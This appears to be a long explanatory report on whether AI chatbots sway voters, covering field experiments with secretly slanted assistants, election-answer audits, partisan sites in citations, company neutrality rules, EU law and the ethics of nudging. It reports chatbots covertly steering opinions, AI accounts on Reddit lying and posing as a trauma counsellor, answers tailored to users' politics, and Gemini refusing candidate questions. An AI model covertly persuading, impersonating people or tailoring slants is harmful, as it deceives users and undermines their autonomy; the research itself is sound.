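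Even these brief remarks made people somewhat suspicious. On five-point scales, people in the first group agreed slightly more than those with the unmodified assistant that their assistant was biased (by 0.12 points) and trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also a little less willing to keep using or recommend it, although they trusted it about as much and used it about as often.

Velez and colleagues infer that a company would gain little by secretly instructing its chatbot to change users' political views. To gain more, it would have to make the chatbot raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, which users and outside auditors would be more likely to notice. Chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

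That conclusion is reasonable for a chatbot that has to steer conversations towards a topic, but the researchers deliberately kept their instructions mild and did not train the models to be more persuasive, which a determined company might do. They also had the assistant contradict every participant. In the studies by Sharma and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, people noticed a slant mainly when it went against their views, so a company that pushed people further in the direction they already leaned might arouse less suspicion.

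### The wider case for doubt

The field experiment supports an older argument about persuasion, which Chen and colleagues applied to chatbots. A message has to reach people before they can accept it, and survey experiments guarantee that it reaches them. When Chen and colleagues offered people on Meta's platforms a dollar to talk to a chatbot, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 of them sent at least two messages.

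They also asked 12 experts how much of a political video's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median guess was 14 percent, but the guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that shifting a settled view is harder still. Simon accepts that AI has made persuasion cheap, citing Chen and colleagues' estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. However, that estimate assumed that chatbots would keep all of their laboratory effect in real life and that advertisements would keep only 1 percent. If advertisements kept 14 percent, as the median expert guessed, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

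*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws on real campaigns to cast doubt on AI's power to persuade. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans did about 90 percent of that spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign had chatbots text voters, and 1.7 percent replied. Tadepalli also notes that OpenAI's first report on covert propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT covered five, none of which gained a real audience.

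This is good evidence that AI hasn't given campaigns an overwhelming new power. It is weaker evidence about small effects, because a four-point polling error could hide a one-point shift in either direction. AI-written advertisements also differ from conversations, and all of these campaigns had to seek out an audience.

In one respect, experiments may understate what chatbots can do. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests based on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI had people rate arguments by its model GPT-4o, and the ratings placed them at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. Researchers from Zurich secretly posted the model's comments on the forum itself, where its accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds.

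The two tests measured different things, and the secret accounts lied; one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch still thinks that AI persuasion probably has little effect in the wider world. But the people on the forum had raised the topic themselves and wanted to hear counterarguments, so they are more like someone researching a vote than someone who gets a campaign text.

### When the user raises the topic

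The resident who asks a chatbot about the congestion charge has already chosen the topic and is giving it her attention, which campaigns struggle to get people to do. Simon's point about settled views applies to the commuter but not to her. We can't learn much about undecided people from the field experiment either, because only 99 people in the group that got hidden arguments were neutral about basic income at the start.

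The answer she would get differs from both of the experiment's treatments. The hidden arguments were asides in conversations about something else. Her whole answer would be about the charge, so a slant could affect which studies it includes, which city it uses as an example and what it leaves out. In the open conversation, the chatbot set out to challenge the user's existing view, if there was one, and kept arguing when the user replied. An ordinary answer wouldn't press her like that, and she might stop reading after four paragraphs. The effect on her may therefore not lie between 1 and 21 points.

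A smaller test by the same researchers comes closer. Before the main experiment, they spent nine days testing a different hidden instruction on the 4,423 people who had signed up. If someone brought up social media, half of the assistants gave a balanced account of its effects on mental health. The other half argued that it was beneficial, did not volunteer harms, worded their web searches to find evidence of benefits and cited sources that supported that view. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so the topic reliably came up.

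The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. Three weeks later the difference had fallen to 0.10, and after nine weeks it was too small to detect.

The slant mostly changed people's beliefs about the evidence. They became less likely to say that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health, or that scientists agree social media is harmful. The second effect was still detectable eight weeks after the first survey. But support for banning under-16s from social media, the only policy question, hardly changed (0.045 standard deviations, well within the range of chance). A slanted answer about the congestion charge might similarly change what the resident believes about traffic without changing her vote, at least straight away.

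The researchers did not preregister this test, and they chose the topic for the participants. Someone researching a topic because she has to vote next week may read more carefully, or may be more ready to act on what she reads. A better test would let people research a real upcoming vote with their usual assistant, randomly give some of them a slightly slanted version, and ask both groups afterwards what they believe and how they voted. But the researchers would have to correct the slant before the vote or risk influencing the result, and correcting it would make the effect on voting hard to measure.

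### What a one-point shift adds up to

Suppose 400,000 people vote on the congestion charge and 120,000 of them use the same assistant, which leans towards the charge. If it increases support among its users by one percentage point, 1,200 people vote yes instead of no. The gap between the two sides changes by twice that number, because each switch adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other:

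change in the margin = 2 × share of voters who use the assistant × shift in support

Here that is 2 × 0.3 × 1, or 0.6 percentage points. The assistant would change the result only if the no side would otherwise have won with less than 50.3 percent of the vote.

The one-point estimate from the field experiment is an average over everyone in the group, including people who never saw a hidden argument, so it doesn't need to be reduced further for low exposure. But the estimate is uncertain, and its 95 percent interval corresponds to anywhere from 4,440 votes switched in the intended direction to 1,920 in the other.

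An assistant with 100 million users can switch many votes, but whether it changes a result depends on what share of voters use it, how many of them ask it about the vote, and how close the vote is. If only a tenth of the 120,000 asked, slanted answers would have to shift their support by ten points to switch the same 1,200 votes.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. It is most likely to matter if the assistant pushes everyone the same way, many voters use it shortly before they vote, and they hear little from the other side. A local vote that newspapers barely cover may fit these conditions better than a presidential election.

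In other cases, small shifts cancel out. Two equally popular assistants with opposite slants would leave the total roughly unchanged, as would one assistant whose answers lean at random. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Stafford writes that people persuaded one way will probably also face persuasion from the other side, especially during an election campaign, and that whatever led them to their old view is likely to pull them back. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, an immediate correction reversed the effect of a misleading chatbot.

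The shifts in the field experiment would have largely cancelled out in a real vote, because the assistant argued against whatever each person believed. It moved opponents of a basic income 0.057 standard deviations towards it and supporters 0.022 away from it. There were nearly twice as many supporters, so average support would have risen by only about 0.006 standard deviations. A company trying to win a vote would instead push everyone in the same direction.

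An assistant that agreed with each user would also leave the average opinion about the same if the two sides were equally large and equally easy to persuade. The result of the vote might not change, but supporters and opponents would move further apart and hear less of the case against their own view.

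## What deployed chatbots answer on contested questions, and the rules they follow

How much a slanted assistant could affect the congestion-charge vote depends on how many voters ask it about the vote and what it tells them. Surveys roughly estimate how many ask. Researchers find out what voters are told by running audits, in which they question the chatbots people actually use and score the answers.

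### How many people ask

In February 2026, about four in ten US adults said they searched for information with chatbots, and 13 percent said they got news from them, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Pew asked in August 2025 how often people got news from chatbots, 9 percent chose "often" or "sometimes" and another 16 percent chose "rarely", for a total of 25 percent. It's unlikely that about half of these people had stopped by February. The later figure is probably lower because people who rarely get news from a chatbot don't think of news as one of the things they use it for.

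Estimates for elections vary even more. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, cites figures ranging from 8 percent of US adults, in a Pew survey, to 40 percent, in a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

Undecided voters may be among the least likely to ask chatbots about elections. In a poll described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 9 percent of people with no preference between the parties said they were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 15 percent of Democratic voters and 17 percent of Republican voters. The undecided also expected to use every other source of information less.

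Surveys can miss AI use that people don't notice or remember. Someone who reads the AI summary above her Google results may not count that as using AI, and 60 percent of US adults told Pew that they read such summaries. "Election information" also covers everything from finding a polling place to asking whom to vote for, so a survey that uses the term doesn't separate people who asked when the polls close from people who received voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one person who received such advice, a liberal Democrat named Taylor who was torn over the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. She asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic voting options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

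### How an audit works

Auditors use a fixed list of questions, so that a difference between two answers can't come from the question. They change one thing at a time, such as the information the chatbot has about the user, and ask each question more than once because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. People or another language model then score the answers. Finding out whether anybody believed the answers takes an experiment like those in the last two sections.

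For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions and 22 variations on each, 12,606 in all. They put these to twelve models almost every day from July to November 2024 and, according to Fortune (2025), collected more than 16 million responses. Companies have since replaced all of these models, but the study exposed problems that affect any audit.

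Chatbots' answers to contested questions have changed over time, sometimes gradually and sometimes overnight. Some changes followed announced updates, while others had no known explanation. An audit can therefore be out of date as soon as a company adjusts its model. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating one of its audits a few weeks later will probably give different results, and that a user's location, language and subscription also affect the answers.

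The models also changed their answers in response to lines such as "I am a Democrat". Google's Gemini models changed theirs most, followed by Claude and then OpenAI's GPT models. The test showed that a model's answers about an election could depend on who seemed to be asking, though Cen and colleagues didn't expect real users to introduce themselves like this.

Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers worked out an implied prediction from other answers. They asked each model how different groups of voters would respond to exit-poll questions. Suppose, to simplify, that a model expects 60 percent of Harris voters, 20 percent of Trump voters and 44 percent of all voters to answer yes. Harris's implied share of the vote, *w*, is then the value that makes the groups add up:

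44 = 60*w* + 20(1 − *w*)

This gives *w* = 0.6, a win for Harris. The implied winner changed from one exit-poll question to another, so there was no consistent forecast behind the refusals. But auditors can't treat a refusal as proof of neutrality, because a chatbot's other answers can still imply a winner.

### Answers that depend on the user's politics

Most people don't tell a chatbot which party they support, but it may infer this from earlier conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) the opinions of two invented users. One supported legal abortion, gun control and diversity programmes and had no worries about vaccination. The other took the opposite position on each. They entered these opinions either as custom instructions, where users describe themselves, or through conversations that ChatGPT stored in its memory.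 They then started new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects.

The answers followed the users' apparent politics. Answers to the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Answers to a third, neutral user were closest in wording to those for the Democratic user with custom instructions, which the researchers take as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left. Overlap in wording is weak evidence of a political leaning, since two answers can share most of their words and still reach opposite conclusions.

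The invented users were also more political than most real users. ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers repeated their statements ten times, and it stored the Democratic user's opinion on abortion only after eight messages of discussion.

The Princeton researchers avoided this problem by recruiting 160 people who already used ChatGPT. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, the participants used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no information about which setting had produced it.

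Even two answers without memory differ a little, so the researchers measured how much further apart the answers were when only one used memory. Memory increased the gap by 0.12 standard deviations (p < .001), or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. On average, answers with memory moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party (p < .05). The sources and tone hardly changed, so the answers seem to differ in what they emphasised. The Algorithms+Elections Project describes these results as preliminary.

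Users would find it hard to notice a slant as small as a tenth of a point. If the commuter has complained to ChatGPT about the congestion charge before, its next answer might include slightly more about what drivers pay, and he would have no other version to compare it with.

The judges found outright voting recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for advice. Advice like Taylor's could still occur, because she pressed Claude further and told it what she wanted to achieve, whereas everyone in the audit asked set questions. A chatbot can also favour a candidate without naming them. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots tend to favour certain parties when users ask whom to vote for.

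### Errors about how to vote and who is standing

Three audits before the midterms produced failure rates of 0, 29 and 90 percent on questions about deadlines and polling places, even though these questions have right answers and so should be the easiest to audit.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers four chatbots and a wider range of news topics.

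| Audit | Election questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February 2026 | Voting procedures and candidates in three states | A factual error | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting procedures in ten states, asked in English | An incomplete, unclear, outdated or wrong answer | 29% |
| Forum AI, spring 2026 | The midterms more broadly | A factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source | 90% |

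Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the third column. Forum AI marked an answer as failed if anything on its list was wrong, while Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that just under 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error.

The zero is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. In an earlier round, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained errors, so ChatGPT did improve, although the second round covered three states instead of six. Partway through the second round, however, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. When States United asked Google's AI why, its answer mentioned accuracy and making money from search, but a chatbot's account of its maker's motives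 isn't good evidence of them.

ChatGPT also left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. States United counted these answers as accurate because everyone they listed was a candidate. Leaving out a candidate may do more harm than a wrong date to someone forming an opinion, because she can't consider a candidate she hasn't heard of.

De la Fuente and colleagues counted missing information as a failure if it could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. About 12 percent of the English answers were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's chatbot, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while the other four models scored between 61 and 66 percent. The average fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in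 Spanish.

These rates probably overstate how often voters across the country got bad answers, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards built into the consumer products. The differences among the four weaker models are too small to mean much.

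The researchers also asked leading questions based on false claims about matters such as voting machines and noncitizen voting. All six models usually corrected the claim, and none endorsed one more than 4 percent of the time. This is a good result for one-sided questions that contain a checkable falsehood, but the audit can't show how the models would handle a question such as "Why is the congestion charge unfair?", which contains nothing to correct.

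### What the chatbots read

When a voter asks about a current race, the chatbot has to search the web, and the pages it finds affect its answer. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the last 18 days before the midterms. Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources.

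The models also searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6 percent. GPT rarely searched for polls. About a quarter of its citations were to government sites, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. Neither choice of sources favours a party, but a voter could learn who was ahead from Claude and what the candidates promised from GPT.

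A search tool can also introduce a political lean. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* compared Google News with a system built from GPT-4o and a news database. Both mostly found left-leaning outlets, Google News more so. In a check on about 80 American queries, 72 percent of the articles from the GPT-4o system came from left-leaning outlets. When the researchers kept the same language model but replaced the database with Bing, 35 percent came from left-leaning outlets and 57 percent from right-leaning ones. An auditor who finds a slant in an answer therefore can't assume that it comes from the model, and a researcher who connects a model to a different search tool isn't testing the product people use. An outlet's lean is only a rough guide to the content of a particular article.

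Before the midterms, political groups set up websites that looked like local newspapers. NewsGuard analysts tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving twelve of these sites, six on each side, and published the results in Politico Magazine. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. Readers couldn't have guessed from the names that The Alaska Independent belonged to a group called American Independent Media, or that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator.

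ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, least often, in 29.2 percent. The percentages imply that each chatbot gave 24 answers, and that ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 and Grok in 7. That gap is probably real, but most of the smaller gaps between chatbots could be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, so the chatbots may simply have found more of their articles.

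The prompts involved the sites that the analysts were looking for, so 48 percent isn't an estimate of how often voters come across those sites. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the analysts as writing that voters are getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". The analysts' figures don't establish this claim, because they count citations, and an answer can cite a partisan page for a plain fact.

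NPR found a clearer case of such a site affecting an answer. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up a network of fake local news sites that Google's products avoided promoting. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected, according to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). When NPR asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who ran the site.

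Anyone who opened the Beacon's front page could have noticed that it covered only one man. But few people click through from an AI summary, so when a chatbot repeats the site's claims under a newspaper's name, most users miss their best chance to notice this.

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots and search engines handled foreign propaganda, and the chatbots failed less often. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. But the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to such media.

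None of these audits shows how many voters saw such answers or changed their minds because of them. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that the researchers behind MIT's audit of the midterms said it was too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

### The makers' rules and how they test them

The companies have published similar rules for political questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that an assistant must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. By default, it should describe the significant views on a topic fairly and give more detail on those that are better supported. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that Claude should be reticent in the way that professionals who deal with the public are. Claude should offer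 balanced information, use neutral rather than loaded terms, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself.

Google has relied more on declining to answer. During the 2024 elections, its Gemini app refused questions about candidates and parties. This avoids taking sides, but users have to look elsewhere for an answer. Google's switch to showing only links in early 2026 had much the same effect.

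Grok's instructions have been the most distinctive. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok in its published prompt to look for sources representing all parties, to assume subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The company removed the line about political incorrectness within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. A chatbot's written rules don't reveal much about which sources it cites. In Miyazaki and Thompson's audit, Grok cited the New York Times more often than any other news outlet.

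OpenAI and Anthropic have also published ways to measure even-handedness. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A language model checked the answers for five faults, including stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully and inflaming the user's position. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than its predecessors, and that its models were least neutral when answering strongly worded liberal prompts.

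The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it is little help to a voter who wants to know how often answers about politics are biased.

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses pairs of opposite requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and one for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. Another model grades whether the two responses show equal care. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Anthropic's own model did the main grading, though its grades put two competitors above Claude.

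Both tests concentrate on requests that already lean toward one political side. The resident who types "congestion charge effects" hasn't asked for either side, so her question has no opposite to pair it with. Her answer depends on which effects the chatbot mentions and which pages it reads. A model could score 97 percent on paired essays and still always put air quality first when answering her question.

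Independent researchers have come closer to testing such answers. In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers to 30 political questions. People thought that most models leaned left, and on many of the questions Democrats agreed. Perceived slant is a useful warning, but it can't settle whether an answer is fair, since readers might also see slant in an accurate summary of lopsided evidence. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote, which fits OpenAI's rules. Its answers also shifted slightly towards the user's own party, which fits less well, since nothing in the rules justifies describing a Senate candidate differently to a Democrat and a Republican.

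### What the law forbids

Breaking a company's own rules isn't necessarily illegal. The strictest relevant law is the EU's AI Act, which has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The ban applies only when all of these conditions hold. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. Their objective or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

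The words "objective or effect" mean that a company can break the law without intending to change anyone's behaviour, and the Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm. But the techniques must still be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. If the resident's chatbot leads with air quality because its search tool happened to rank those pages first, a regulator would probably struggle to identify such a technique.

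An operator who secretly told a chatbot to win votes for the charge while posing as a neutral guide would meet that condition much more easily. The regulator would then have to show that voters made a decision they would not otherwise have made. An effect as small as the one in the field experiment on basic income would be hard to prove for a whole city, and harder for any one voter.

The requirement of significant harm is another obstacle to applying the ban. The harm described in the preamble is mainly to people's health or finances, though it can build up over time. The commuter would lose money if the charge passed, but his own vote would almost certainly not have decided the outcome. A regulator could argue that the harm fell on all the city's drivers, since the ban also protects groups. Opponents would reply that a charge adopted by public vote isn't the kind of harm the Act covers.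 The ban therefore seems unlikely to cover a mild slant in search answers, and it would be hard to apply even to a deliberate campaign.

Other rules depend less on proving manipulation. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote as high-risk, and requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight. This would cover a chatbot built to campaign for the charge, but probably not a general assistant that people happen to ask about it. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order requires ideological neutrality only of language models that federal agencies buy.

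The EU's Digital Services Act may come closest to the resident's case. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and civic debate, including unintended ones. A slant in the AI summaries of one of these search engines could count as such a risk, even if no single voter could show harm.

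## The ethics of steering opinion

A slanted answer can wrong its reader even if it is legal, and so can a well-meant one. Suppose a chatbot detects that a commuter only looks for evidence against the congestion charge, and it starts adding material on air quality without telling him. He ends up better informed, but when he finds out, he might still object that nobody asked him.

### The autonomy objection

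His complaint rests on three premises:

1. A person's opinions should rest on their own assessment of the reasons.
2. Some designs change people's opinions by other means.
3. Changing someone's opinion in this way without their consent wrongs them, even if the new opinion is better.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a similar case against nudges in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They distinguish freedom, meaning the options people have, from autonomy, meaning the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who offers a voluntary pension plan gives her staff a new option. If she sets a default because she knows they won't get round to changing it, they keep all their options, but their savings now partly reflect her tactics.

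Hausman and Welch think that covertly influencing people's decisions can be worse than openly forcing them to act. A driver who resents the seat-belt law still knows what she is doing and why. A government that made people brush their teeth by flashing subliminal messages during television programmes would be interfering with how they make up their minds. Gingerich (2015) quotes Hausman and Welch's conclusion that attempts to undermine people's control over their own decision-making are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as overt coercion.

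Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, asks whether people would endorse what influenced their choices. Someone buying a new car will often add an expensive radio that they would not buy the next day. When somebody points this out, they try to be consistent, either by skipping the radio or by deciding that it is worth the money on any day, because they don't think the date of purchase is a reason to buy it. Many nudges rely on quirks like this, so they "work best in the dark", when people don't notice what is influencing them.

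Online, a designer can influence users without being noticed. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, accept that manipulation can cost people money but consider the damage to autonomy the deeper harm. If users don't know that someone is trying to change their minds, they can't take that into account when they decide what to think.

Most of this debate is about what people do rather than what they believe. Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025), in *Nudging for judging that p*, complain that philosophers have applied the idea of a nudge to beliefs without thinking much about how it needs to change. People can't simply decide what to believe, whereas a customer who notices the fruit at eye level can still choose the cake. Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, therefore replaces freedom of choice with rational control, so that a nudge must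 leave people able to revise the belief when they meet further evidence. It must also leave the facts in front of them unchanged, so the chatbot isn't nudging the commuter when it adds facts about air quality. He can still object that it chose those facts to sway him and didn't tell him it was doing so.

### How much of an opinion has to be one's own

The first premise is too demanding if taken literally, because the commuter can't measure the air pollution himself and has to trust someone who did. Trusting a good source is one way of assessing reasons. Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, points out that people have always depended on specialists, from canoe makers to accountants, and have learned to judge them by signs such as their past accuracy and whether they mean well.

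People also have limited time, and Sunstein argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* that autonomy sometimes calls for nudges because they let people save their attention for what they care about most. Someone who had to choose the order of every paragraph she read would have little energy left to form an opinion about a policy such as a congestion charge.

In Koralus's view, a judgement belongs to someone if it would survive the questions they ought to be able to answer, whoever raises them. People can meet this standard because they don't have to have asked all those questions already. His example is a hungry person who normally orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and who would make the same choice after an hour's thought. A banner showing what is most popular today makes him worry about missing out, so he orders that instead. The banner removed no options and contained nothing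 false, but it led him to a choice he wouldn't stand by.

By this standard, an opinion the resident forms in six minutes with a chatbot can be her own, provided she would still hold it after somebody asked her about night workers or bus funding. The standard is hard to apply from outside, since a designer can't easily know which opinions people would keep when questioned. But it gives the first premise a defensible meaning, which is that a design threatens autonomy when it moves people towards views they would drop on reflection, or makes that reflection less likely.

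### Unavoidable influence and chosen influence

Thaler and Sunstein answer the second premise by arguing that if every way of presenting options affects people, it makes little sense to object to a design for doing so. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) writes that people always exercise agency within some choice architecture, his and Thaler's term for the setting in which people choose. A chatbot writing a four-paragraph answer, for example, has to leave out most of the evidence and put one paragraph first.

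Koralus thinks this proves less than it seems to. Researchers have to work hard to find framing effects of any size, and many choices come out about the same however they are worded. He also objects to calling every circumstance "architecture", which he compares to calling uncharted rainforest a garden. That is a fair criticism of the general claim, but it applies much less to chatbots, because someone builds the assistant, trains it and writes its instructions.

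The better reply is that unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberate influence. Hausman and Welch accept that a designer may shape choices when this can't be avoided, but they see deliberate shaping as different because it "imposes the will of one agent on another". Grundmann likewise argues that intentional nudging is avoidable, even though irrelevant influences on people may be inevitable.

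Suppose the designer of the resident's chatbot has to decide which effect of the charge to mention first. He could choose air quality because he wants her to vote yes, let the software pick at random for each user, or have it follow a published rule, such as starting with the effect that applies to the most people. In each case, the first effect mentioned will probably influence her a little, but the designer substitutes his judgement for hers only if he chooses the order to get her to vote yes.

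A designer can also act on the same motive by choosing a rule for the answer it tends to produce. One check is whether he would keep the rule if it started favouring the other side. He is also choosing to steer opinion if he discovers that an accidental order wins votes for the charge and leaves it alone because he likes the result.

Hausman and Welch also treat some nudges as harmless because they correct a weakness without pushing towards any option, such as cooling-off periods that give people time to reconsider a purchase. A chatbot does something similar if it asks both supporters and opponents of the charge "what would change your mind?", but asking only opponents would favour one side.

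### Influence that works through reasons

Levy rejects the second premise for a class of designs he calls nudges to reason, which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. He starts with research on corrections. In one study, conservatives became more hostile to Barack Obama after a liberal news channel, citing a liberal think tank, corrected a myth about his policies. When the channel and the think tank were both conservative, the correction worked. Other research found that Republicans who corrected myths about Obama's health reforms convinced people on both sides.

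Levy argues that a designer who picks the messenger on this basis is appealing to reason, not exploiting tribal loyalty. People usually need strong evidence before they admit something that hurts their own cause, so listeners are right to give such an admission extra weight. Levy counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, even if the person is unaware of it, and he thinks sensitivity to who is speaking meets that test.

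A chatbot could tell the commuter about a motoring group that opposed the charge and later admitted that traffic had fallen. That seems a legitimate way to get his attention, but the admission is strong evidence only if it is typical of what such groups found. If the chatbot read reports from twenty motoring groups and picked the one that had changed its mind, it would be exploiting the commuter's sound reasoning by giving him a misleading sample. To avoid this, it would have to tell him what the other nineteen said.

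The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that nudges to reason respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy replied that Keeling had shown at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways. The twenty motoring groups are an example of such use, and a chatbot that can search thousands of pages for a messenger the user finds congenial makes it easy to produce more.

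Levy later went further, arguing in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges in general work by giving reasons. A default, for example, can act as a recommendation from whoever set it. Grundmann answers that people often stick with a default because changing it takes effort, and would do so even if it carried no recommendation. He adds that people who judge a politician's competence by how much they like that politician aren't responding to a reason either.

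The experiments on covered search results fit both accounts, since people may have skipped a result because they trusted its warning or because they didn't want to click again. The reason can differ from person to person even when the design is the same, so a designer has to find out why people respond to the interface and not just describe it.

### Whether someone can know what a nudge made them believe

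Grundmann defends nudging even when it bypasses reasoning altogether. In his example, a court convicts John, a charismatic party leader, of murder on overwhelming evidence, but his followers won't accept it. Alicia, who handles the court's public relations, knows he is guilty. She frames the story to make him look suspicious and picks photographs that make him look ugly. Mia, one of his followers, stops liking him and therefore comes to believe that he did it. Grundmann argues that Mia may nevertheless know that John is guilty.

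Grundmann relies on a theory in which knowledge is safe belief. A belief is safe if the method that produced it gives only true beliefs, both in reality and in situations that could easily have arisen. Grundmann thinks a method can include things outside the believer's head, just as someone who reads the time off a clock depends on whether the clock works. On this view, Mia's method is "believe what Alicia steers me to believe" rather than "believe the worst of ugly people", which would be unsafe. Her method is safe if Alicia knows the facts, wants Mia to have true beliefs, and steers her systematically and effectively. Mia must also have answered any good evidence she has against the belief.

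Grundmann presents this as a conditional because many philosophers think that knowledge also requires evidence or some skill from the knower. In a reply with the same title, Matheson and Joly Chock (2021) raise concerns about his argument and suggest that he dismissed another argument for the same conclusion too quickly. In his answer to critics, Grundmann (2021) maintains that nudging does not give people reasons, at least in cases like Mia's.

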